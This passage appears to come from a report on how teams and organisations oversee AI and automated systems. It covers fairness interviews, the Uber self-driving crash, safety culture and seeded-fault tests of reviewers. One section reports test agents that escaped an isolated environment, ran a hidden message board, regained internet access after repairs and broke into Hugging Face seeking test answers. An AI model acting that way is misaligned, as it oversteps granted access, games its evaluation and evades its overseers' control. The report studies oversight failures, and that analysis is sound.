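Other participants attached fairness work to something their companies already required. One data scientist's proposals for a fairness checklist were repeatedly rejected. But the company required every team to complete a privacy assessment before launching a product, and the data scientist's group added fairness questions to that form. People from other teams later got in touch, wanting to help.

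Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking. Every product team is asked the questions, but a team can answer them badly and still launch. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last without more resources from senior management. Smaller companies may not have a privacy process to build on.

Some participants gave fairness a score because engineers paid attention to numbers. One product manager rated models from 1 to 10 and observed that engineers "just don't like low scores". Another admitted that such numbers left out much of what fairness means. As with the maturity ratings described earlier, a team may work on raising the score without making the product fairer.

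### Authority, hierarchy and lost experience

In June 2024, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held workshop sessions on human and organisational factors in AI risk. The speakers came from universities, companies, research groups and laboratories. The proceedings record their views and examples and do not report a new study.

The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) reports a discussion of why people keep quiet. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School named oppressive hierarchies, fear of seeming incompetent and fear of seeming negative. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists in a cross-functional team who worked closely with users but had little authority and had to compromise on practices they considered important.

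Valentine also cited a study in which, as an organisation automated more tasks, fewer people had the experience to know when and how to intervene. If this is common, a team's miss probability could rise over the years without any change in staffing or procedures. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting accidents. A manager who used those reports to judge oversight could wrongly conclude that it had improved.

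Another session was about who should decide what counts as good performance. In the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University observed that organisations often leave experts in the field out of designing the tests, which can make the results misleading. In the head-scan example, engineers might count every missed bleed equally, although a radiologist would know that some are far more urgent.

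Organisations are also setting up formal review of AI. David Bates of Harvard described committees in medicine that review AI issues, and praised the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente for cataloguing its AI systems and appointing a chief AI officer. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that every organisation whose AI could cause harm should have a chief AI officer. Naming an officer may at least clarify who is responsible, but neither speaker gave figures on how many failures these committees or officers catch.

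### Whether collaboration improves oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, the research on collaboration is weak:

| Research | Participants | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues, experiment | 1,411 professionals deciding alone | Actual choices between applicants |
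| Gaudeul and colleagues, interviews | 13 volunteers | Opinions and reported habits |
| McNamara and colleagues | 168 students and developers answering alone | What people said they would do |
| Nahar and colleagues | 45 practitioners | Experiences and opinions |
| Deng and colleagues | 23 practitioners | Experiences, opinions and ideas for change |
| National Academies | Invited speakers | Expert opinions and examples |

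Only the hiring and lending experiment measured decisions with real consequences, and its participants did not collaborate. The interview studies are about collaboration but do not compare the failures caught by teams that collaborated with those caught by teams that did not.

The interviews are still useful for deciding which failures to include in a model. One credible account is enough to establish that a company can reject a fairness checklist several times, or that a data scientist can lack the authority to insist on good practice. But the interviews don't show how often each failure occurs or how much a remedy would help.

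*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined studies covering more than 4,758 practitioners. This is good evidence that many people find the work difficult, but even a sample this large can't show an effect on harm, which requires a different kind of measurement.

The choice of participants may also exaggerate the case for collaboration. People who volunteer to talk about fairness work probably think companies should do more of it. Deng and colleagues did not interview the engineers who, according to one participant, walked out of meetings and left her to do most of the work. Those engineers might have said the meetings were too long or never led to a decision.

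Most of the remedies remain proposals. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues recommend clearer records of who is responsible for what, more planning, and education that helps specialists understand each other. Deng and colleagues suggest creating formal jobs for fairness work and counting it toward performance targets. A doctoral project on the same problems, *CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, points out that researchers have published many such recommendations but have seldom tested them in practice.

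### How extra departments can make oversight worse

When everyone shares responsibility for a problem, it may get no attention. Experiments on social loafing give some reason to expect this, since people checked automation less carefully when they thought a crewmate was also checking it. In the fairness interviews, one engineer complained of others "dodging responsibility", and another participant felt responsible for holding the whole team to account. The engineer worked at a small start-up, so people may avoid responsibility even where there are few departments to share it.

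Deng and colleagues mainly blame a lack of rewards, not the number of departments. If they are right, a company could keep many departments involved by giving each one a defined task and time to do it. Their interviews can't show which explanation matters more.

Collaboration also takes time. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues note that late changes to the connections between software components are expensive because several teams have to take part. Suppose a faulty hiring tool unfairly rejects 10 applicants a day. If four departments must approve its suspension one after another, and each takes two days, the tool will unfairly reject 80 people. If one manager could suspend it within a day, the number would be limited to 10.

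Needing everyone's agreement can also cancel the benefit of having more people look for problems. Suppose one department working alone notices 60% of serious failures and acts in time on 95% of those. Four departments together notice 85%, but all four must approve any action, and each independently does so in time in 90% of cases. The table compares these arrangements with a third, in which any department can raise the alarm and one named manager acts in time on 95% of the failures reported:

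| Arrangement | Noticed | Acted on in time, once noticed | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One department | 60% | 95% | 43% |
| Four departments, all must approve | 85% | 66% | 44% |
| Four departments, one manager decides | 85% | 95% | 19% |

These numbers are invented, and the research on collaboration doesn't include real ones. But they illustrate the difference between who can report a problem and who must agree before anything happens, which companies often treat as one question. Letting more departments report problems mainly raises the chance of noticing a failure, while requiring more departments to approve a response lowers the chance of acting in time.

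Approvers can prevent unnecessary shutdowns. A hiring tool can usually stop for a day with little harm, so one manager's decision may be enough. Suspending the head-scan tool could delay treatment for patients with bleeds whose scans it would have moved up the worklist, so there is a stronger reason to consult the radiologists first.

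## What incident investigations say about teams

Accident investigators can use video and computer logs to reconstruct what a real team did, whereas interviews depend on memory and most experiments use invented tasks. Their reports give some of the most detailed evidence on who noticed a failure, who could have stopped it, and where information stopped being passed on. But each report covers one case, usually investigated because it ended badly.

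### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

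The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and could take control at any time. The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had designed it to leave an emergency like this to the operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her less hard.

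The operator had completed a three-week training programme and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and ignorance of the system as factors in the crash. She met two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, since she had the power to act and knew what to look for, but she failed a third because she did not keep paying attention.

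Uber had also rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in her work in the last quarter of 2017. Managers can evidently rate an overseer highly on these qualities without knowing whether she watches the road.

### The change from two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and labelled unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made labelling easier, and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that the change let it increase the number of test cars. The change came less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), and other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

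The NTSB found that going from two people to one gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. It is less clear how effective that safeguard was, because the second person's main job was labelling, and experiments on social loafing suggest that a second monitor can add less than expected.

A passenger in a self-driving car may help the operator even without watching the road, since few people would stream a television show at work beside a colleague. If an operator misses 30% of the car's failures when alone but only 5% with a passenger, the passenger has cut the miss probability to a sixth without catching any failures. The dependence formulas in human reliability analysis leave out this benefit because they start from how often each checker misses a failure when working alone.

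Uber's managers could have caught the phone use, because cameras in the cars filmed the operators. They rarely watched the videos, usually did so only after someone reported a problem, and could not tell investigators how often they had checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and no colleague had reported her.

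Uber couldn't tell from those 18 cases whether phone use was rare or common, because it had not chosen the videos at random. Random checks don't have to take long. If an operator uses a phone on one trip in five, a manager who looks at ten randomly chosen trips has an 89% chance of catching it at least once.

Removing the second operator probably weakened the video checks too. The checks depended on reports, and the person in the passenger seat had the best view of what the driver was doing. An analyst who treated the two as independent safeguards would have missed this.

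### What the NTSB meant by safety culture

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised operators ineffectively and done too little about their tendency to become complacent. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture.

The division had no safety department, no manager whose only job was safety and no formal safety plan. It applied its drug-testing policy sporadically. The policy required the operator to take a drug test after the crash, but nobody asked for one, even though a supervisor arrived at the scene immediately.

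Uber later went back to two operators and told the one in the passenger seat to act as a second monitor. A new camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

These changes are sensible, but Uber also improved the driving software and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. If Uber had fewer accidents afterwards, nobody could tell how much of the reduction was due to the people.

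### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to cybersecurity tasks OpenAI had given them in a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet.

OpenAI relied on automated security tools to raise an alarm and on responders to decide what to do about it. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, its staff saw parts of the problem well before the break-in:

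| Date in 2026 | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using a message board during a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
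| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown AI system | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert led responders to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's staff had received an alert two weeks before it started, but did not recognise the link between their agents and Hugging Face until 23 days after the alert.

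Azarkhil's model divides recovery from an error into detecting it, telling others and correcting it. At OpenAI, detection partly worked in May and again in June. But OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the messages. Some staff had known about the board for weeks.

Correction also failed, although the response on 5 July looks competent by ordinary security standards. Responders preserved the evidence, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But by 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board, because the repairs to the damaged service had not addressed their tendency to look for a way out.

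OpenAI has since concluded that agents can behave in ways that don't fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising such behaviour may require specialists in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, as well as security engineers. For example, an alignment specialist may recognise that a model will try again when a security engineer sees only a server that needs rebuilding. This supports cross-functional collaboration better than most of the interviews do, because it concerns a specific response that didn't prevent the next failure.

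All three alerts came on weekends, and the one on 5 July came the day after Independence Day. Companies usually have fewer specialists at work on weekends and around holidays. OpenAI does not say whether staffing affected the decisions, so the timing may be a coincidence, but anyone assessing a team's readiness should check who can be reached at those times.

### Two companies with half the evidence each

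When Hugging Face found the break-in, it did not know who was responsible. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's investigation finally began after an alert about agents' activity inside its own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. When the responders contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Without the alert, the two companies might have taken much longer to realise that they were investigating the same incident.

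OpenAI could not stop everything at once, even after it knew the cause. It began shutting down the tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of models most responsible. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version. A risk model should therefore include the time needed to find every copy of a faulty system as well as to decide to stop it.

### A rule that makes stopping the default

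OpenAI is now writing rules on which signs staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test or isolate a system. It has also expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

In signal detection terms, the new rule lowers the criterion for intervening. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that it was safe to continue. More pauses will be unnecessary as a result. Suppose staff receive 100 severe alerts, of which 2 are real, and clear 70 of the 98 false ones in time. They will pause 30 activities to stop 2 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile for cybersecurity tests, but if every pause delays a colleague's work, staff will be under pressure to clear alerts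 quickly.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after studying what the agents did, so the incident is not a fair test of the system. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, because staff had already received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

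### When every safety process is complete

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still cause a disaster. Normalisation of deviance occurs when people repeatedly depart from a safety standard without anything bad happening, and gradually come to regard the departure as normal.

The idea comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. Engineers had openly recorded damage to the booster rocket seals on earlier flights, but because those shuttles returned safely, the damage came to seem acceptable. When engineers objected the night before the launch, they had to prove that flying was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was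 safe because their organisation had taught them to read the evidence that way.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

- production pressure: delay is expensive, so people who urge caution have to justify it;
- false assurance from past success: people treat a lack of accidents as proof of safety;
- structural secrecy: the division of labour keeps information from people who could act on it;
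- erosion of independent oversight: regulators come to trust the company instead of checking it.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, illustrates the last mechanism. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator. People followed the official procedure, but it no longer provided an independent check.

The mechanisms work through approved procedures, so a company can hold every review and collect every signature while the standard they are meant to uphold falls. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are especially vulnerable to this because they define, carry out and enforce most of their own safety tests.

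The Uber crash supports only part of this. Uber wanted more test cars on the road, which looks like production pressure, but it did not complete every safety process. It had no safety plan and neglected some of its own policies. OpenAI's case fits better. Responders investigated the alerts of June and July, and the tests resumed only after repairs. Information also failed to reach the right leaders, as structural secrecy would predict. But OpenAI's report contains no evidence that commercial pressure affected the decision to let the test continue in June.

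### What a run without accidents proves

False assurance is the easiest of the four mechanisms to quantify. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If a car responded dangerously to a pedestrian once in 20,000 trips, 50,000 trips would produce 2.5 such failures on average.

If operators miss a third of the failures, they will let through an average of 0.83 collisions, and the chance of no collision at all is about 43%. If they miss only 1%, the chance is about 98%. A clean record is therefore only a little more than twice as likely with the better operators. These failure rates are invented, but whenever failures are rare, an organisation can go a long time without an accident even if its overseers pay little attention.

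Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their historical cases illustrate how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. They also point out that people at AI companies are more aware of such dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were, and that changes in the companies' safety policies could reflect learning rather than drift.

One proposed way to tell learning from drift is to compare the dates and direction of a company's policy changes with other events. A company that is learning would be expected to revise its policies in response to new safety information, while a drifting company would be expected to relax them in response to competition. The test is worth doing, although some events would count as both. For example, a rival's powerful new model increases the pressure to compete and provides new information about what AI systems can do.

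### Failures that nobody owns

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) argues that some failures fall between teams' areas of responsibility, so no team owns them. The paper sorts failures into six groups and gives a public incident for each, including a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy.

The most important group for the argument concerns boundaries between teams. Iyer's example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging. An automated debt-recovery system used these estimates as if they were exact, and the government demanded about 1.76 billion Australian dollars that people did not owe.

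Something similar could happen with the head-scan tool. Suppose an update makes its probability scores more erratic but leaves the average unchanged. The hospital's worklist software moves every scan above a fixed score to the top, so urgent scans start to appear too far down. Radiologists complain to the IT department, whose software is working as designed. The IT department calls the vendor, whose own tests show nothing unusual, so the problem remains even though everyone has done their job.

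Even if the vendor withdrew the update and restored the old version, somebody at the hospital would still have to find the patients whose scans waited too long. Iyer calls this rollback asymmetry, and it is easy to overlook because the vendor's system looks normal again.

Iyer rates how well a typical team of each kind can detect, contain and escalate each type of failure. Each ability gets 0 to 2 points, and a total of 2 or less means poor coverage. None of the failures that conventional software teams can experience are poorly covered, but 5 of the 15 are for teams that run autonomous agents. All five scores improve when named owners for three neglected areas, including the boundary with other teams, are added to the model.

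The result is less impressive than it sounds because the model assumes, without testing, that teams running agents lack those owners. Iyer acknowledges this and describes the scores as derived, not observed. Three engineering managers who reviewed the framework recognised most of it from practice, which makes the failures plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

The public incidents don't settle the question either. In the Air Canada case, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and a tribunal held the airline liable. That dispute was between a company and a customer, and the airline might still have had a named manager for the chatbot. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no AI model, as Iyer acknowledges.

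OpenAI's response is better evidence of an ownership problem. The company has promised to clarify who may pause activities and which teams must take part in a response, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear.

Iyer proposes that teams on both sides of a boundary jointly name an owner for it. This should help if they name one person with authority on both sides, but if they name two, each could leave the problem to the other.

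### Why investigators find weak cultures

An accident usually has several causes, and investigators have to choose which to emphasise. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car that Uber was testing, but Uber turned it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, reported by the NTSB, the braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. An investigator could therefore attribute the crash mainly to the disabled braking system, without mentioning culture.

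The NTSB also discusses the brakes, but it treats the decision to turn them off as part of how Uber managed risk, which is reasonable for an agency that makes recommendations to organisations. OpenAI investigated itself and wrote mostly about its agents and technical controls. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, although that advice may have been the most important human decision in the case.

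Hindsight makes such decisions look worse than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says only that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. To judge between these descriptions, we would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had seen and how many of those had been serious. Letting the test continue was an understandable mistake if 200 earlier alerts had come to nothing, but a bad decision if the staff had seen only five and two had been serious.

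Findings about culture are especially prone to hindsight bias because the word covers so much. An investigator who knows that somebody died can find neglected policies and unanswered complaints in almost any organisation. The best protection is to rely on facts that somebody could have recorded before the accident. Much of the case against Uber rests on such facts, since an inspector visiting in February 2018 would have found no safety manager and hardly any video checks.

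Even then, we would need to know how many organisations with the same weaknesses had no accident. Imagine 100 companies that test self-driving cars, of which 80 have a weak safety culture. The table compares what happens if culture makes no difference with what happens if a weak culture triples the risk:

| | Culture makes no difference | Weak culture triples the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at the 80 weak companies | 8 | 24 |
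| Accidents at the 20 strong companies | 2 | 2 |
| Share of accidents at weak companies | 80% | 92% |

Someone who investigated five of these accidents would probably find a weak culture in at least four, whether or not culture contributed to them. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review shows that normalised deviance is widespread, but the pattern would be a poor predictor of accidents if most companies without accidents had it too.

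An analyst can use these investigations, like the interviews on collaboration, to identify branches for an event tree, but not to estimate the probabilities of those branches. The OpenAI case is a good reason to add one branch for a warning that never reaches the right leader and another for a test that resumes too early.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a useful comparison between cars with one operator and cars with two, but distraction is much more common. Uber was already filming its operators in 2017, before and after it removed the second one. It could have counted how often drivers looked away under each arrangement, and might have learned before anyone died how much the second operator helped.

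## Whether team capability and culture can be measured

An analyst needs some measurement of the teams to give one a lower miss probability than another. Critics object that culture has no predictable effect, that people rate themselves too favorably, and that experts disagree about error probabilities. These objections are strong against questionnaires and expert ratings, but weaker against counting how many known errors a team catches.

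### Culture is not a component

Kroll and colleagues, using a comparison from Silbey, warn that an organisation can't install safety culture like an operating system. In their view, culture emerges from an organisation's history, its norms and who holds power in it. A practice that makes one team safer may therefore not help another.

In experiments that Kroll and colleagues cite, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when that person didn't really disagree or when the others saw the role as a formality. A hospital could appoint an official critic of its head-scan tool and record the appointment, but the critic would make little difference without access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions.

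This is a serious problem for any risk model that applies a fixed multiplier for good culture or teamwork, as SPAR-H does for work processes, because a multiplier that is right for one plant may be wrong for another.

A property can emerge from many interactions and still be measurable. A traffic jam emerges from the behaviour of thousands of drivers, yet a city can measure how long it lasts. An analyst who knows that a team catches 90% of failures can use that figure without knowing how much culture contributes to it, as long as conditions stay roughly the same. Kroll and colleagues also accept that some team training substantially improves safety, when it helps people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles and gives them a shared understanding of the system.

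Site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running, is one discipline that combines measurement with culture. A team decides in advance how much failure is acceptable. For example, a service that has to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up this "error budget", the engineers have grounds to delay new features.

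Kroll and colleagues think the budget works because leaders have committed in advance to reliability. Leaders can usually still overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. At a company whose leaders had made no such commitment, the same budget would change little. A hospital could likewise set a limit on how many of an AI tool's errors its radiologists miss in tests. It could measure whether they exceeded the limit, but its culture would determine whether anyone then restricted the tool.

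### What safety-culture surveys can predict

Some teams probably overrate themselves more than others in surveys, which can put the teams in the wrong order. The order would still be right if every team rated itself half a point too high. But people who are afraid to report a fault may also be afraid to admit this in a survey, so the worst teams may overrate themselves the most.

Organisations can also change a measurement they don't like. Kroll and colleagues describe an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank, which showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. A company whose team score can lower its AI risk rating has a similar temptation, since a better score can postpone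 expensive work.

Outside assessors have less reason than managers to rate an organisation's culture generously, but they still depend partly on what employees are willing to tell them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has guidance for its own assessments of safety culture at nuclear plants, which examine whether a plant's policies, programmes and processes give safety issues enough attention.

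It matters more whether the results predict safety. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, studied this in US nuclear power operations. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite that study and four others as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. They suggest that culture evaluations could serve as a leading indicator, giving warning before performance gets worse. Their employer, Oak Ridge Associated Universities, carries out such evaluations, so they have an interest in the answer.

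An association between culture and performance doesn't show that one causes the other. A good culture may prevent accidents, but employees at a plant with no accidents may also conclude that its culture is good. A well-funded plant may also have both better equipment and happier staff. Surveying people before measuring performance helps only a little, because a plant that did well last year will probably do well again. A stronger test would compare plants with similar past records, or follow plants whose culture scores changed and see whether their performance changed afterwards.

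The strength of the association matters too. Suppose a survey of 60 plants finds a correlation of 0.3 between culture scores and performance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few plants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.51. Even if the true correlation is 0.3, knowing a plant's culture score narrows the range of its likely performance by only about 5%. That could help a regulator decide which plant to visit first, but it would be a poor reason to halve the estimated probability of error at a plant.

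Safety culture is hard to measure partly because researchers have no agreed definition of it, so two surveys of the same plant may measure different things. A "safety conscious work environment" is narrower and easier to define. It is one in which managers encourage employees to raise safety concerns with management or the regulator, and employees don't fear retaliation. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, prepared for the NRC, looks for a connection between this kind of environment and human performance.

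This is close to what an AI overseer needs, and a hospital could ask its radiologists about it directly. But it is only one part of safety culture, and the same doubts about cause and effect apply. A literature review for the NRC calls for more attention to how organisations create and maintain their safety cultures, which a single survey can't reveal.

### When analysts disagree about the same task

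Human reliability analysis avoids self-ratings, but it relies on the analyst's judgement. Suppose two analysts use SPAR-H to estimate how often radiologists fail to notice an error by the head-scan tool. They disagree only about whether the task is highly complex and whether communication in the department is poor. One considers both ordinary and gets an error probability of 0.01. The other applies multipliers of 5 and 2 and gets 0.1. If the tool fails on 2% of outputs, the first analyst expects the radiologists to miss 200 failures per million scans, and the second expects 2,000.

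Analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. The International HRA Empirical Study and a later US study therefore compared analysts' predictions with what reactor crews did in simulators. This is the right kind of test because the crews' behaviour doesn't depend on the analysts' opinions.

Simulator time is expensive, however, and a small number of crews can't confirm a very low error probability. If the true error probability were 0.004, 20 crews would all complete a task without failing 92% of the time, but this would still happen 44% of the time if the probability were 0.04, ten times as high. A small study is better for testing whether analysts can tell hard tasks from easy ones than for testing the exact probabilities they estimate.

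Larger datasets can help. SACADA, a database developed by the NRC, and HuREX, a South Korean system, record how crews perform in simulators. To estimate an error probability of 0.004 to within about half its value in either direction, researchers would need to observe around 15 failures, which would take nearly 4,000 attempts.

Those records still describe reactor crews. People who review AI output are easier to measure in one respect, because they do the same task many times a day. If each radiologist in a department of ten received two test cases a week, the department would have about 1,000 results in a year and could estimate its own miss probability without borrowing a base value from the nuclear industry.

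### Counting the seeded faults that reviewers catch

A seeded fault is a known error added to a stream of work to test whether reviewers catch it. Two publications from 2026 recommend using seeded faults to measure oversight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is about AI systems that write, defend and test software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, is about organisations that use many AI agents at once. Neither reports a new experiment on overseers.

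Counting the defects reviewers catch is better than asking them how well they are doing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. Participants were confident even while they missed defects that gave no outward sign. They missed them because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A questionnaire would have recorded their confidence but not the defects they missed.

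To test the radiologists, a hospital's safety staff could take old scans with confirmed bleeds, remove the tool's warnings, and add the scans to the ordinary worklist. They would need a reliable way to intercept the reports before anybody acted on them. They should also include scans that the tool judged correctly, as Ghanem recommends for software, to count false alarms.

Suppose the radiologists catch 14 of 20 seeded faults. The obvious estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but 20 faults are too few to be sure. An analyst can show the uncertainty by starting with a uniform prior, which treats every catch rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updating it with the result. The mean estimate is then:

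**mean catch rate = (faults caught + 1) / (faults seeded + 2)**

For 14 out of 20, the mean estimate is 15/22, or 0.68. The updated distribution is a Beta with parameters 15 and 7, which puts 95% of the probability between about 0.48 and 0.85. The miss probability therefore has a mean of 0.32 and probably lies between 0.15 and 0.52.

The table compares this result with two others. The last column applies each estimate to 1,000 outputs of which 20 are wrong.

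| Faults caught | Mean catch rate | 95% interval | Expected misses among 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 6.4 (3 to 10) |
| 17 of 20 | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.95 | 3.6 (1 to 7) |
| 140 of 200 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 6.0 (5 to 7) |

If one team catches 17 of 20 faults and another catches 14, the uncertainty intervals for their catch rates overlap a lot. Given only these results, the probability that the first team is better is roughly 85%. On that evidence, a manager might reasonably send the second team on a course but shouldn't publish a ranking. With 200 faults, the estimated catch rate is precise enough to use in a risk model.

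The calculation assumes that the test cases fairly represent the people and conditions that matter. If one radiologist handles all 20 faults on a quiet morning, the interval applies only to that radiologist on quiet mornings. The hospital should spread the test cases over its staff and shifts.

Reid and colleagues suggest a way to separate skill from workload. Overseers first examine past outputs with enough time and resources to establish the right answers, and the organisation then measures what they catch under their normal load. If a team catches 18 of 20 errors with plenty of time but only 12 in an ordinary shift, it probably needs more reviewers or fewer cases more than a course in spotting errors.

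Seeded faults can be manipulated, though less easily than questionnaires. Reviewers may notice that every test scan comes from the same old scanner, or a manager may choose easy cases before an audit. Ghanem warns that attackers who learn the test cases can optimise against them, and recommends keeping the cases confidential and changing them regularly. The same precautions would stop reviewers from memorising the cases.

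### Why seeded faults may be too easy

People who invent errors for a test tend to choose recognisable ones, while the AI system's own mistakes may look plausible. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents flagged 91% of tool faults that came with an explicit error message, but only 59% of those that produced a plausible wrong value. People may behave differently from AI agents, but a test of obvious errors would probably overstate how well people catch mistakes too.

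Ghanem's "coincident-failure ratio" is a way to measure this problem:

**ratio = miss rate on the system's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors**

A ratio of 1 means that reviewers miss the system's own errors as often as seeded ones. If reviewers miss 20% of seeded errors but 40% of the system's own, the ratio is 2. An analyst who relied only on the seeded errors would then expect reviewers to miss 4 of every 20 real errors, when they actually miss 8.

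Ghanem developed the ratio mainly for AI models that check other models' work. A model that writes insecure code may also classify that code as normal, so it is bad at detecting its own mistakes. The ratio also applies to people. Ghanem predicts that it will be higher for reviewers who see the machine's verdict before they record their own judgement, because they adopt some of the machine's assumptions. Nobody has directly tested this prediction. If it is right, an organisation could reduce its miss probability by having reviewers record their judgement first.

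To calculate the ratio, an organisation has to find errors that its reviewers missed. It could take a random sample of approved outputs and have specialists examine them slowly, as Reid and colleagues propose for past cases. But the specialists may overlook some of the same errors, especially if they trained in the same place as the reviewers, and the ratio would then be too low.

Ghanem also recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error and again whenever the model changes. Reviewers might be good at catching a coding model's memory errors but share its blind spots about who should have access to a file. An average over both types would hide those blind spots.

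### Override rates, review times and queues

Other measurements come from records that a review system can keep automatically. One is the override rate, which Ghanem suggests comparing with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine makes mistakes and an overseer never overrides it, the overseer isn't really reviewing.

If overseers see every output, the comparison gives a minimum for the miss probability:

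**miss probability ≥ 1 − (override rate / failure rate)**

Suppose an AI system fails on 2% of outputs and its overseers override 0.5%. Even if every override is right, they catch only a quarter of the failures, so their miss probability is at least 75%. If they overrode 2% instead, they might be catching every failure or rejecting only good outputs, so the signal detection estimate described earlier also needs a test of skill.

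Review time and queue length indicate whether reviewers have enough time to do the job. Suppose 400 outputs arrive during an eight-hour shift and a proper review takes three minutes. Two reviewers can handle 320, so the queue grows by 80 each shift. If the queue stays short, they must be spending no more than 2.4 minutes on each output on average. They may have become faster, or they may have started to skip steps. A falling catch rate on seeded faults would suggest that they are skipping steps.

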